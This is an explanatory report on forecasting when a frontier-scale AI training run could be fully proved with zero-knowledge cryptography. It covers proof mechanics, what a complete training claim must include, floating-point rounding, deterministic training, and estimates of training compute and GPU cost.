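# Forecasting when a frontier-scale AI training run could be cryptographically proved

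## What a proof of training is and why its cost decides its use

A proof of training is a short cryptographic certificate showing that the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine its behaviour) came from running a stated training procedure on stated data. The developer produces the certificate, and anyone else can check it without repeating the training. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built such a system for a network with 10 million weights (*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). Frontier models take between 10^25 and 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, and no one has proved a run near that size. The main obstacle is that making a proof costs far more than the training itself.

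### Training and how to measure it

A neural network is largely a chain of matrix products with simple non-linear functions in between. In a tiny layer, for example, two inputs of two numbers each form a matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the layer's weights form a matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The first entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19.

The forward pass computes each layer's outputs, from the first layer to the last. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. It takes two more matrix products per layer, one for the gradients of the weights and one for the signal passed back to the previous layer. The weight update then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. A training run repeats these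 steps many thousands of times on successive batches of data.

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplications and additions. Multiplying A by B takes eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 FLOP. Multiplying large matrices takes roughly one addition per multiplication, so each weight accounts for about two FLOP per token (a word or fragment of a word) in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. The weight update adds little because it happens only once per batch. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 3.3 trillion tokens takes roughly 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

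### Why anyone would want a proof

Lawmakers use this count as a rough proxy for a model's likely capability. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a general-purpose model above that level is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider then has extra duties, which the Commission's *General FAQ* lists as model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

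Developers report their own compute figures. The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate compute from chip-hours or from the size of the model and its data, within a margin of 30%. Since August 2026 the Commission has had some leverage over developers who misreport, because it can demand information and access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. But it still relies on the developer's own records, because the amount of computing used in training can't be determined from the finished weights alone.

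This reliance is harder to accept between rival states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. They distinguish checking that declared (self-reported) uses of computing comply with the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist. A proof of training helps only with declared uses, because a developer could prove one run honestly and carry out another in a hidden data centre.

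Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found cryptographic proof of training in four, which is some evidence of demand. But this literature uses the term loosely. The example Koopmanschap and Barten give of such a protocol is a 2023 design by Shavit, who, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale and proposed checking the logs of sampled chips instead. The proposals call for assurance about training runs, and a method that takes less computation might provide enough of it.

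Regulators want openness, while developers want to protect their models and data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives this conflict as a motive for the field. Unlike an ordinary audit, a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so a regulator could check a run without holding the weights.

### How such a proof works

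The prover, here the developer, produces the proof, which takes a great deal of computation. The verifier, here a regulator or a foreign inspectorate, can check it with little computation and without having to trust the prover.

The prover starts with a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of a large body of data. In the example, the prover would publish one fingerprint for A and another for B. According to Balan and colleagues, the fingerprint reveals nothing about the data, and the prover cannot later pass off different data as the original. The prover can still open the commitment at chosen points, showing the data's value there and that it is consistent with the fingerprint.

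The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Numbers wrap around at the prime as hours do on a clock, so 43 + 60 = 2 modulo 101. This is useful because every result is exact, whereas floating-point arithmetic rounds. It also helps that two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so checking them at one random point will almost certainly expose a difference.

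Suppose the prover claims that C is the product of A and B. The verifier could recompute all four entries of C, but a real layer would have millions. Instead, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and uses them to combine the entries of C into a single value. The first number gives the two rows the multipliers 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, and the second gives the two columns the multipliers 1 − 5 = −4 and 5. Multiplying each entry by its row and column multipliers and adding the results gives 166, which is 65 modulo 101. If the claim is true, A and B must give the same value. Combining the rows of A with the row multipliers gives (7, 8), combining the columns of B with the column multipliers gives (10, 12), and 7×10 + 8×12 is also 166.

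This still leaves a sum, with two terms here and thousands in a real layer. Sumcheck is a protocol that reduces a claim about such a sum to a claim about one random point. The prover sends a polynomial, here g(x) = 70 + 24x + 2x², whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms, 70 and 96. The verifier checks that they add up to 166, picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198, which is 97 modulo 101. The prover then opens the two commitments at that point, which gives the verifier the blended values of A and B, 11 and 18. The verifier multiplies them and checks that the product matches g(4), as it will if the prover has been honest. Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 terms takes ten rounds.

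A false claim almost always fails at the last step. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the blended value would have been 181, and the prover would have needed a false polynomial to match it. That polynomial could agree with the true one at no more than two of the 101 possible values of x. Real systems use far larger fields, in some cases with numbers about 256 bits long, so the chance that a false claim passes is negligible.

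Non-linear functions are awkward to express as sums and products, so they need different treatment. For example, the layer might finish by taking the square root of each entry and rounding it, which turns 19, 22, 43 and 50 into 4, 5, 7 and 7. The two parties fix a table of all valid input-output pairs in advance. A lookup argument then proves that (19, 4), (22, 5), (43, 7) and (50, 7) all appear in the table.

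The witness is the set of all values that the prover must account for. In the example, these are the entries of A, B and C and the four lookup pairs; training adds the gradients and the updated weights. To cover a whole run, the prover repeats the procedure for every step and shows that each step starts from the final weights of the previous one. Abbaszadeh and colleagues combine the proofs of successive steps into one, so the certificate does not grow with the length of the run.

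### Why checking is cheap and proving is dear

The verifier checks only a few random points, however large the matrices are. In the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues, the prover needs 22 minutes for each training step, while the verifier needs 103 milliseconds in total for any number of steps.

Matrix products account for most of the work in training, but they are not the main reason for this gap. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, though each matrix has only a million entries, and the prover's work in sumcheck grows with the number of entries. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, attribute most of the gap to four other factors.

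The first source of overhead is the arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they have matrix units built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use field elements of 31 to about 256 bits. Multiplying two elements of about 256 bits takes many smaller integer operations, and until very recently provers did not use the matrix units at all.

The witness is also large, because a prover must account for all the intermediate values, most of which ordinary training can discard after use. For a single fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model, Xia and colleagues cite a total of about 2.9 terabytes of memory allocated across the layers. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Even this was a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model.

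Size affects the other two factors. The prover must encode and hash every committed value, or run it through elliptic-curve arithmetic, and must move the data in and out of memory too small to hold it. Where Xia and colleagues could time data movement, it took at most 8% of the proving time, which is less than the general argument suggests. Memory capacity mattered more, because it determined whether a proof could run on a given chip at all.

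The overhead factor, k, is the cost of proving a computation divided by the cost of running it efficiently on comparable hardware. If a training step takes one second on a GPU and its proof takes 1,000 seconds on the same GPU, k is 1,000, about the ratio Xia and colleagues cite for a fine-tuning step. The baseline has to be efficient because a slow one would understate any prover's overhead.

### Full proofs and their substitutes

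The forecast concerns full proofs, which cover every forward pass, backward pass and weight update without relying on trusted hardware or random sampling. Several substitutes need much less computation, but each gives up part of the guarantee. With random sampling, the verifier checks only some of the steps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replay a random selection of steps, which slowed a run with 2 billion weights by a factor of at most 1.19. Sampling is much better at catching widespread cheating than rare cheating. If the verifier replays 1% of steps, replay alone has a 99% chance of missing a single forged step, but less than a 1% chance of missing all of 500 forged steps. Trusted hardware relies on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*,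 put its overhead below 7% for running an 8-billion-weight model, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Re-execution means running the work again, usually in part, and comparing results, which requires a computer that both sides trust with the code and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates partial re-running as likely to be effective for checking what data or architecture a developer used.

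### The forecast as a single relation

A full proof becomes affordable when

run cost × k ≤ the most that someone will pay for the proof.

If an Nvidia H100 GPU performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP on these chips costs about $14 million. With k at 1,000, the proof would cost about $14 billion.

Each term changes over time. Let h be the factor by which general computing per dollar improves each year. It lowers the cost of the run, and the cost of the proof falls with it, because k is a ratio between the two. Let a be the factor by which k itself falls each year, through better proof methods, better software and chips that suit proving better than they suit training. For a run of fixed size, such as one at the EU threshold, the price of a proof after t years is then

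run cost today × k today ÷ (a × h)^t.

If the compute used in each year's largest run grows by a factor g annually, the price of proving that run must also be multiplied by g^t, so the price falls only while a × h is greater than g. The amount someone will pay may also grow, for instance if a treaty comes to depend on the proof or if training budgets rise.

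## Decide exactly what the proof must cover

The computing time needed for a proof of training means little without the exact claim that the proof supports. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a "proof of training" for models with more than a billion weights that takes about a minute. Abbaszadeh and colleagues need 22 minutes to prove one training step of a far smaller network. Most of this gap arises because the two proofs cover different claims. The faster proof covers one evaluation of a finished model on 512 tokens, which takes about 1.3×10^12 FLOP for a model with 1.3 billion weights. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is more than seven trillion times larger.

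### What a full claim contains

A full claim describes one long chain of calculations. Let W(t) be the weights after step t, B(t) the batch of data for that step and R(t) any random numbers that the step uses. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, and these form the optimiser's state, S(t). The claim is that every step satisfies

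W(t), S(t) = Update(W(t−1), S(t−1), Gradient(W(t−1), B(t), R(t))),

where Gradient stands for the forward and backward passes. The chain must start from the committed initial weights and end at the committed final weights.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, set out a detailed version of this claim. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of the whole procedure. The specification lists every operation in a training step, along with the optimiser, the rule for choosing batches, the number format and the order in which chips combine their results. Each part of the claim closes off a way of cheating:

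| Part of the claim | What the proof must show | What a developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | They match a commitment made before training and came from a stated random generator | Start from a model trained in secret and prove only the last stretch |
| Data and its order | Every batch comes from the committed dataset, in the order that a committed rule gives | Train on forbidden data |
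| Random seeds | Committed seeds determine every random choice, such as the shuffling of the data | Pick "random" values that steer the result |
| Forward and backward passes | The gradients follow from the current weights and batch | Insert gradients from somewhere else |
| Optimiser update | The new weights and optimiser state follow from the gradients and the stated settings | Skip updates or change the learning rate |
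| Final weights | They match the model that the developer releases or submits | Prove one model and deploy another |

The proof should cover how the initial weights were produced, which is easy to overlook. *zkDL* (2023), an early system, commits to the initial weights along with the data and labels. But a commitment only shows that the weights did not change afterwards, and a developer could commit to weights that had already been trained with 10^25 FLOP. To rule this out, the developer can derive the weights from a seed with a public generator and prove that calculation too. Peigné and colleagues leave this step to a later version of their design.

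*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) offers a useful test for the middle of the chain. The proof should fail if the developer uses data from outside the permitted set, skips or reorders updates, or changes settings such as the learning rate. However, that system covers only the fine-tuning of a small add-on, not the training of the underlying model.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

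The chain above assumes that the developer knows the sequence of operations and the data in advance. Two common features of frontier training violate this assumption.

A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has roughly a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for any one token. The proof must also cover the router's choices. According to Peigné and colleagues, the developer would have to commit to the chosen experts at every step, prove that those experts had the highest scores, and fix a rule for ties. Rounding alone can create ties. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, scores of 0.5012 and 0.5009 both become 0.5. The claim must also include any extra terms in the training objective that spread work evenly among the experts.

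In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It attempts a task, a rule or another model scores the attempt, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These attempts do not exist before training, so the developer cannot commit to them in advance, but can commit to the random seeds and sampling settings and later prove that the model at that stage would have produced exactly those attempts. This adds a proof of inference (running the model to produce output) for every generated token.

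The scores also need proof. If the score depends on whether a program passes its tests, the proof must cover running the program. If a separate reward model gives the scores, that model's training needs a proof too, or the verifier must accept the model without one. Peigné and colleagues recommend starting with fixed rules for mathematics and code, which don't require a reward model.

An outside environment is harder to cover because no calculation on committed data can reproduce a live web page or a human rating. The developer can commit to a record of the environment's responses and prove that the model trained on that record, but the proof cannot show that the record is genuine. A signature from whoever runs the environment would help, but verifiers would have to trust that party. A simulated environment could go inside the proof, but every operation it performs would add to the computation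 needed to produce the proof.

Peigné and colleagues' base design excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, although they describe both as increasingly important at the frontier. A price for proving a conventional model's pre-training, the long first stage of training on text, therefore doesn't cover proving a typical frontier model from start to finish.

### Claims that sound similar

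zkLLMPoT certifies an outcome of training. The auditor first chooses a measure, usually the loss, which is a score for how badly the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable values. The developer then commits to the finished weights. Only after that does the auditor reveal the test sequences, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. Finally, the developer proves that the committed weights produce the stated loss on those sequences.

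This can be informative. Liang and colleagues cite earlier results in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a difference an auditor could easily detect. But the proof doesn't cover the backward pass, the optimiser or the training data, so a developer could copy a rival's model, or use ten times the declared compute, and still obtain the same certificate. Liang and colleagues draw this contrast themselves and warn that the certificate doesn't guarantee a model's provenance or safety. They also calculated their reported times by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic numbers, rather than by timing one complete proof for a trained model.

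Other proofs certify a single property of the training process. Xia and colleagues describe a proof that the developer limited the influence of each training example and added the declared amount of random noise, two steps that protect the privacy of people in the data. ZkAudit, which Allen and colleagues review, combines two kinds of claim. The developer commits to the data and weights and proves that the weights came from training, and auditors can later request proofs of other facts about the data or the model. These later proofs require little additional computation only because the computationally intensive training proof already exists.

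The design of Peigné and colleagues falls short of a full proof because the verifier checks only a random sample of steps and, within each large matrix, a random sample of entries. If it checks 4,605 entries per matrix, the verifier is almost certain to notice when at least 1% of the matrix's entries are wrong, but it could miss a smaller change. Peigné and colleagues clearly distinguish their intended claim about the whole run from the sampled claim that their proofs establish. Their cost estimates apply to the sampled claim.

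Xia and colleagues note that a provider can choose weights that make a nominally large model behave like a much smaller one, and even an exact proof of its output will still pass. The same problem could arise in training if an agreement used a proof of training as evidence that a developer had built a capable model.

### Why rounding is a problem

GPUs train with floating-point numbers, which, unlike the prover's field elements, keep only a fixed number of significant digits. BF16 keeps 8 binary digits, FP32 keeps 24, and the common FP8 formats keep 3 or 4. After each operation, the chip rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold.

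Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can hold only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. Chips usually add in FP32, where the same thing happens at 16,777,216. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, and unless the developer fixes the order in which the threads' results are added, two runs of the same code on the same data can produce different weights.

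Rounding also breaks the quick check on matrix products. In the earlier example, random multipliers combined the four entries of C into 166, and A and B gave the same value. If the chip had rounded the entry 43 to 44, C would have given 154, and the verifier would have rejected an honest prover. Accepting small mismatches does not help, because the multipliers are random field elements and can turn an error of 1 into almost any value in the field.

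A developer who wants a full proof has three main options: prove a fixed-point copy of the run, train in integers from the start, or prove the rounding itself.

### Proving a fixed-point copy

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole number of small units. With units of 0.01, 1.37 becomes 137 and 2.51 becomes 251. Their product is 34,387, which stands for 3.4387. To return to units of 0.01, the prover divides by 100, rounds to 344, and shows that the remainder, −13, lies between −50 and 49. In a long sum of products, the prover can add the exact products and round once at the end, using sumcheck for the sum and a lookup for the rounding.

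Most provers for neural networks use fixed-point arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues object that a fixed-point proof certifies a different computation from the one the developer's GPUs performed. They accept this difference for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove that a particular sequence of GPU operations occurred.

The objection is strong when the copy covers a whole run. Small differences carry forward from step to step, so the copy ends with different weights from the original. The proof would then cover a model the developer never released. The developer could release the copy instead, but that amounts to training in fixed point.

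One answer is to restart the fixed-point copy from the real weights at every step and prove that the real result is within a stated error of the copy's result. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* already states its guarantee subject to such tolerances. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) applies a similar idea to inference by checking the values a GPU produced in BF16 against calculated limits on rounding error. Honest runs of two small models never exceeded the limits, but the test used only a dozen prompts per model and one software engine.

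Whether a bounded error suffices depends on how it can build up. Suppose each step moves a weight by 0.001, up or down at random, and the proof tolerates an error of 1% of that movement. Over 100,000 steps, the honest movements largely cancel out, typically leaving the weight about 0.3 from where it began. A dishonest developer who uses the full tolerance in the same direction every time can shift it by 100,000 × 0.00001 = 1. Later gradients would counteract some of this drift, but a tolerance that looks tiny for one step might still leave enough room to steer the weights towards those of a model trained elsewhere. In mixture-of-experts models, a slight error can also make the router pick a different expert and change the output abruptly.

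### Training in integers

The gap disappears if the training run itself uses integers, because the proved computation and the actual one are then identical. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes this approach for inference. It defines a language model entirely in integer arithmetic, including its rounding and its choice of each token, and proves the output bit for bit.

Integer sums are exact in any order as long as they do not overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 such products. The largest layer dimension in Llama 3.1 405B, a large conventional model, is 53,248, well under that limit. Current AI chips such as the H100 already support this arithmetic, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that it would make the fast matrix check work again.

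It is still uncertain whether models learn as well this way. Gradients vary greatly in size, and rounding can erase small updates. If weights move in units of 0.01, for example, an update of 0.0001 rounds to zero. The update step is a small part of the computation, so developers can keep a more precise copy of the weights for it, but the coarser format must still represent the gradients accurately enough for training.

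The evidence from inference is mixed but mostly encouraging. *ZKTorch* (2025) matched the accuracy of the standard baselines across a widely used set of test models. Xia and colleagues cite a system in which 12-bit integers closely preserved the output of small language models. But *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed point cut the accuracy of a small language model from 85.65% to 77.14%, and that a network for estimating age from photographs failed to converge. These results depend heavily on how many digits the format keeps and how carefully the developer scales the numbers, so the poor ones do not show that fixed point must fail.

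It is still unclear whether integer training works for large runs. Xia and colleagues list accuracy in training as an open question, and Peigné and colleagues report that no frontier model uses 8-bit integers throughout pre-training. The industry's move towards FP8 and even 4-bit floating point shows that training can tolerate low precision, but addition in those formats still involves rounding. Developers must also choose integer training before a run begins, so it cannot help with models that already exist. If it needs more compute to reach the same quality, that extra compute should count as part of the proof's overhead.

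### Proving the rounding itself

The most faithful option is to prove what the GPU did, including every rounding. The prover splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits. For each addition, it must line up the exponents, add, find the leading digit of the result and show that the chip rounded correctly. A floating-point sum of 10,000 products can need a rounding after every addition, whereas a fixed-point sum needs only one.

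This is possible in principle for any operation in IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, but it takes a lot of computation. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of decision-tree models, uses fixed point for this reason. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) estimates that proving one block of a language model for a single token would take 33.87 hours in floating point, compared with 95.46 seconds in integers.

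ZIP, a system by Riasi and colleagues, shows how hard it is to prove inference precisely without a lot of computation. It proves inference in 64-bit floating point, and the model itself runs at full precision. For non-linear functions, however, ZIP proves only that the reported value is close to the right one from a stored set of simple polynomials that approximate the function. The permitted relative error is 0.09% for two of the functions tested and 9% for GELU, a function common in language models. An honest provider loses no accuracy, but a dishonest one can depart from the true value by up to roughly that margin. Even with this tolerance, ZIP took about 37 hours on a server without GPUs to prove inference on a model with 11 million weights.

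Peigné and colleagues avoid such margins by checking BF16 and FP32 operations exactly. But they calculate that checking every entry of even one large matrix product this way would exceed the capacity of current proof systems, so they sample instead. Their objection to fixed-point copies is sound, but sampling gives up complete coverage. Integer training is a more promising way to meet the objection in a full proof. A forecast should therefore treat an integer run and an ordinary BF16 run as separate cases, each with its own overhead factor.

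### Why training must be deterministic

An exact proof needs the run to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same bits. Storing every step's intermediate values during a frontier run is impractical, since one copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 gigabytes. The developer would instead re-run each step later to recover its values, which must match the earlier commitments exactly.

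For floating-point training, this means fixing the order of every addition. When Peigné and colleagues did this for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s, training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. The slowdown may be larger when developers split individual matrix products across chips, as they often do for large models. Peigné and colleagues found deterministic settings for communication between those chips, but these reduced the speed of large messages by 64% to 89%, and they propose writing custom software to avoid this. Different chips also add and round in different ways, so the developer must specify the hardware in the claim. Integer training removes the problem of addition order, though the developer still has to fix the seeds and the order of the data.

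Hardware faults also make a full proof harder. Peigné and colleagues cite a rate of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which implies roughly 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. Unlike a sampled check, a full proof must account for every error. The developer would have to find and repeat each faulty step before continuing, or include a rule for declared faults in the claim.

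### A checklist for claims of "proved training"

A quoted cost can enter the forecast only if the source answers the questions below that apply to the run.

1. Does the proof cover every training step, or only a finished model, a fine-tuning stage or a sample of steps?
2. Did the developer commit to the data, the procedure and the initial weights before training, and does the proof show where those weights came from?
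3. Do committed rules and seeds determine the order of the data and every other random choice?
4. Does the proof include the backward pass, the optimiser update and the optimiser's state?
5. Are the final weights exactly those of the model that the developer released or submitted?
6. If the model uses experts, does the proof cover the router's choices?
7. If the run includes reinforcement learning, does the proof cover the model's attempts and their scores, and what does the verifier have to take on trust from outside?
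8. Did the run use the same arithmetic as the proof? If the proof tolerates errors, how far could they add up over the whole run?
9. Did someone time a complete proof, or is the figure a sum of separate benchmarks or an extrapolation?
10. How many FLOP of actual training does the proof cover?

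## Set the size of the training run and the price that counts as affordable

The price of a proof depends first on the size of the training run, which developers of the largest models rarely disclose. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that keeps a public database of training compute, estimates that the largest known run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP may already have taken place, but Epoch AI lists none.

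### The largest runs today

The most useful recent figure comes from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some took much less, and the models under that figure include ones that advanced the frontier of AI ability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

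"Most" need not include the largest models, and for those there are only guesses. In a reply to backslashN, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov uses 3×10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and expects about 1.5×10^27 for the large run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Nesov had expected 6×10^27 for a run of that generation, but cut the estimate to a quarter because of the disclosure, a single sentence from a developer. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gave 1.3×10^27 as the probable size of Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, but that guess predates the disclosure.

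Computing capacity no longer prevents a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If each did 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, the site would take 19 days to complete the run.

The official answer to a forecasting question about training compute may rest on an estimate. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether a model trained with at least 10^27 FLOP will appear before June 2027. If the developer doesn't disclose the compute used, the organisers will use Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI labels it speculative.

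The largest training run on record used 5×10^26 FLOP. This forecast uses 10^27 FLOP as a reasonable round figure for the frontier at the start of 2027, though the frontier could be two or three times larger or smaller.

### How to estimate compute that developers don't disclose

The best estimates of training compute use the size of the model and of its training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the figure in the database.

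If a developer reveals only its hardware, researchers estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and the useful speed of each chip. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 4×10^14 FLOP per second perform 3.1×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI used this approach to estimate 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and used similar evidence to estimate 4.6×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. Researchers can also work from a stated cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training took between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

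When none of this is available, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

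The method fails for reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer and so score better than their training compute would suggest. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3. Almost every frontier model now reasons this way, so the public record of training compute has become weaker as runs have grown.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to publish their pre-training losses, which give outsiders another clue to the size of a training run. But loss also depends on the quality of the method, and it does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

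### Which computation the proof has to cover

A full claim covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, so a compute figure for pre-training alone understates the run. By how much is usually unknown, because few developers report compute for the two stages separately.

The chain also includes earlier training. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep training existing base models and release the results as new versions. A proof for such a version must go back to the original random weights or build on an existing proof of the earlier stage. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a convention that fits this reasonably well, since it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, as one model.

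Discarded experiments fall outside the chain, although they are a large part of what developers spend. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute was probably larger, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Leaving experiments out makes a proof much cheaper, but the proof then doesn't cover most of a developer's research compute.

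### How fast the largest runs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. A factor of 5 is the natural starting value for g, though it is probably too high for the years ahead.

The largest known training run has already fallen behind that trend. Its size grew about 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4. Five-fold annual growth from Grok 4 would have brought it to 2.5×10^27 FLOP by July 2026, and Epoch AI knows of nothing close to that. Secrecy may explain some of the gap, since Epoch AI says it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that developers have also found cheaper ways to improve their models.

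Past growth in training compute also came partly from longer runs, and runs cannot keep getting longer for much more time. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach that limit around May 2027 (confidence interval August 2025 to September 2029). Without longer runs, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gets a similar figure, 3.5, by multiplying annual growth in spending (2.6) by annual growth in FLOP per dollar (1.35).

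The supply of chips may slow growth further. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Nesov's projections imply a similar slowdown, from growth of about 3.9x a year between 2026 and 2028 to 2.2x a year between 2028 and 2031.

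A forecast should therefore use a g of about 3.5, with 5 as the high case and 2 as the low one.

### From FLOP to dollars

The conversion takes three steps. The reference GPU is one H100 doing 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^10 GPU-seconds.

Dividing by 3,600 gives 6.9 million GPU-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. Cost scales linearly with compute, so 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and 10^27 about $1.4 billion. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP would cost about $700 million.

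The price of $2 an hour was realistic at the start of 2026 but is now somewhat low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Shorter rentals cost more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98, with Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for a company that rents out GPUs, cites a median of $3.39. A developer that needs millions of GPU-hours would sign a long contract, so $2.35 is the better comparison. That rate raises the price of 10^25 FLOP to $16 million. At $3.39, the same run costs $24 million.

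The assumed speed is about 40% of the H100's advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, compared with about $19 million at 30% of the peak and $11 million at 50%. Training in 8-bit formats can be cheaper, because an H100 performs 8-bit operations up to twice as fast and compute estimates often count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

Two reported costs allow a rough check on price and speed together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI independently estimates from the model's test scores that training took 3.6×10^25 FLOP, which would cost $50 million on the reference GPU. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the smaller AI developer Magic, prices a run with half of GPT-3's compute at about $0.5 million on newer GB200 chips. GPT-3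 took roughly 3.1×10^23 FLOP, so Magic's figure scales to $32 million for 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the reference price.

The reference GPU may thus understate the cost of a run by up to a factor of about two. It is still a convenient unit, because a higher rent raises the cost of the run and the proof by the same factor and leaves the overhead factor k unchanged. But if the budget is fixed, doubling the rent halves the amount of proving it can buy.

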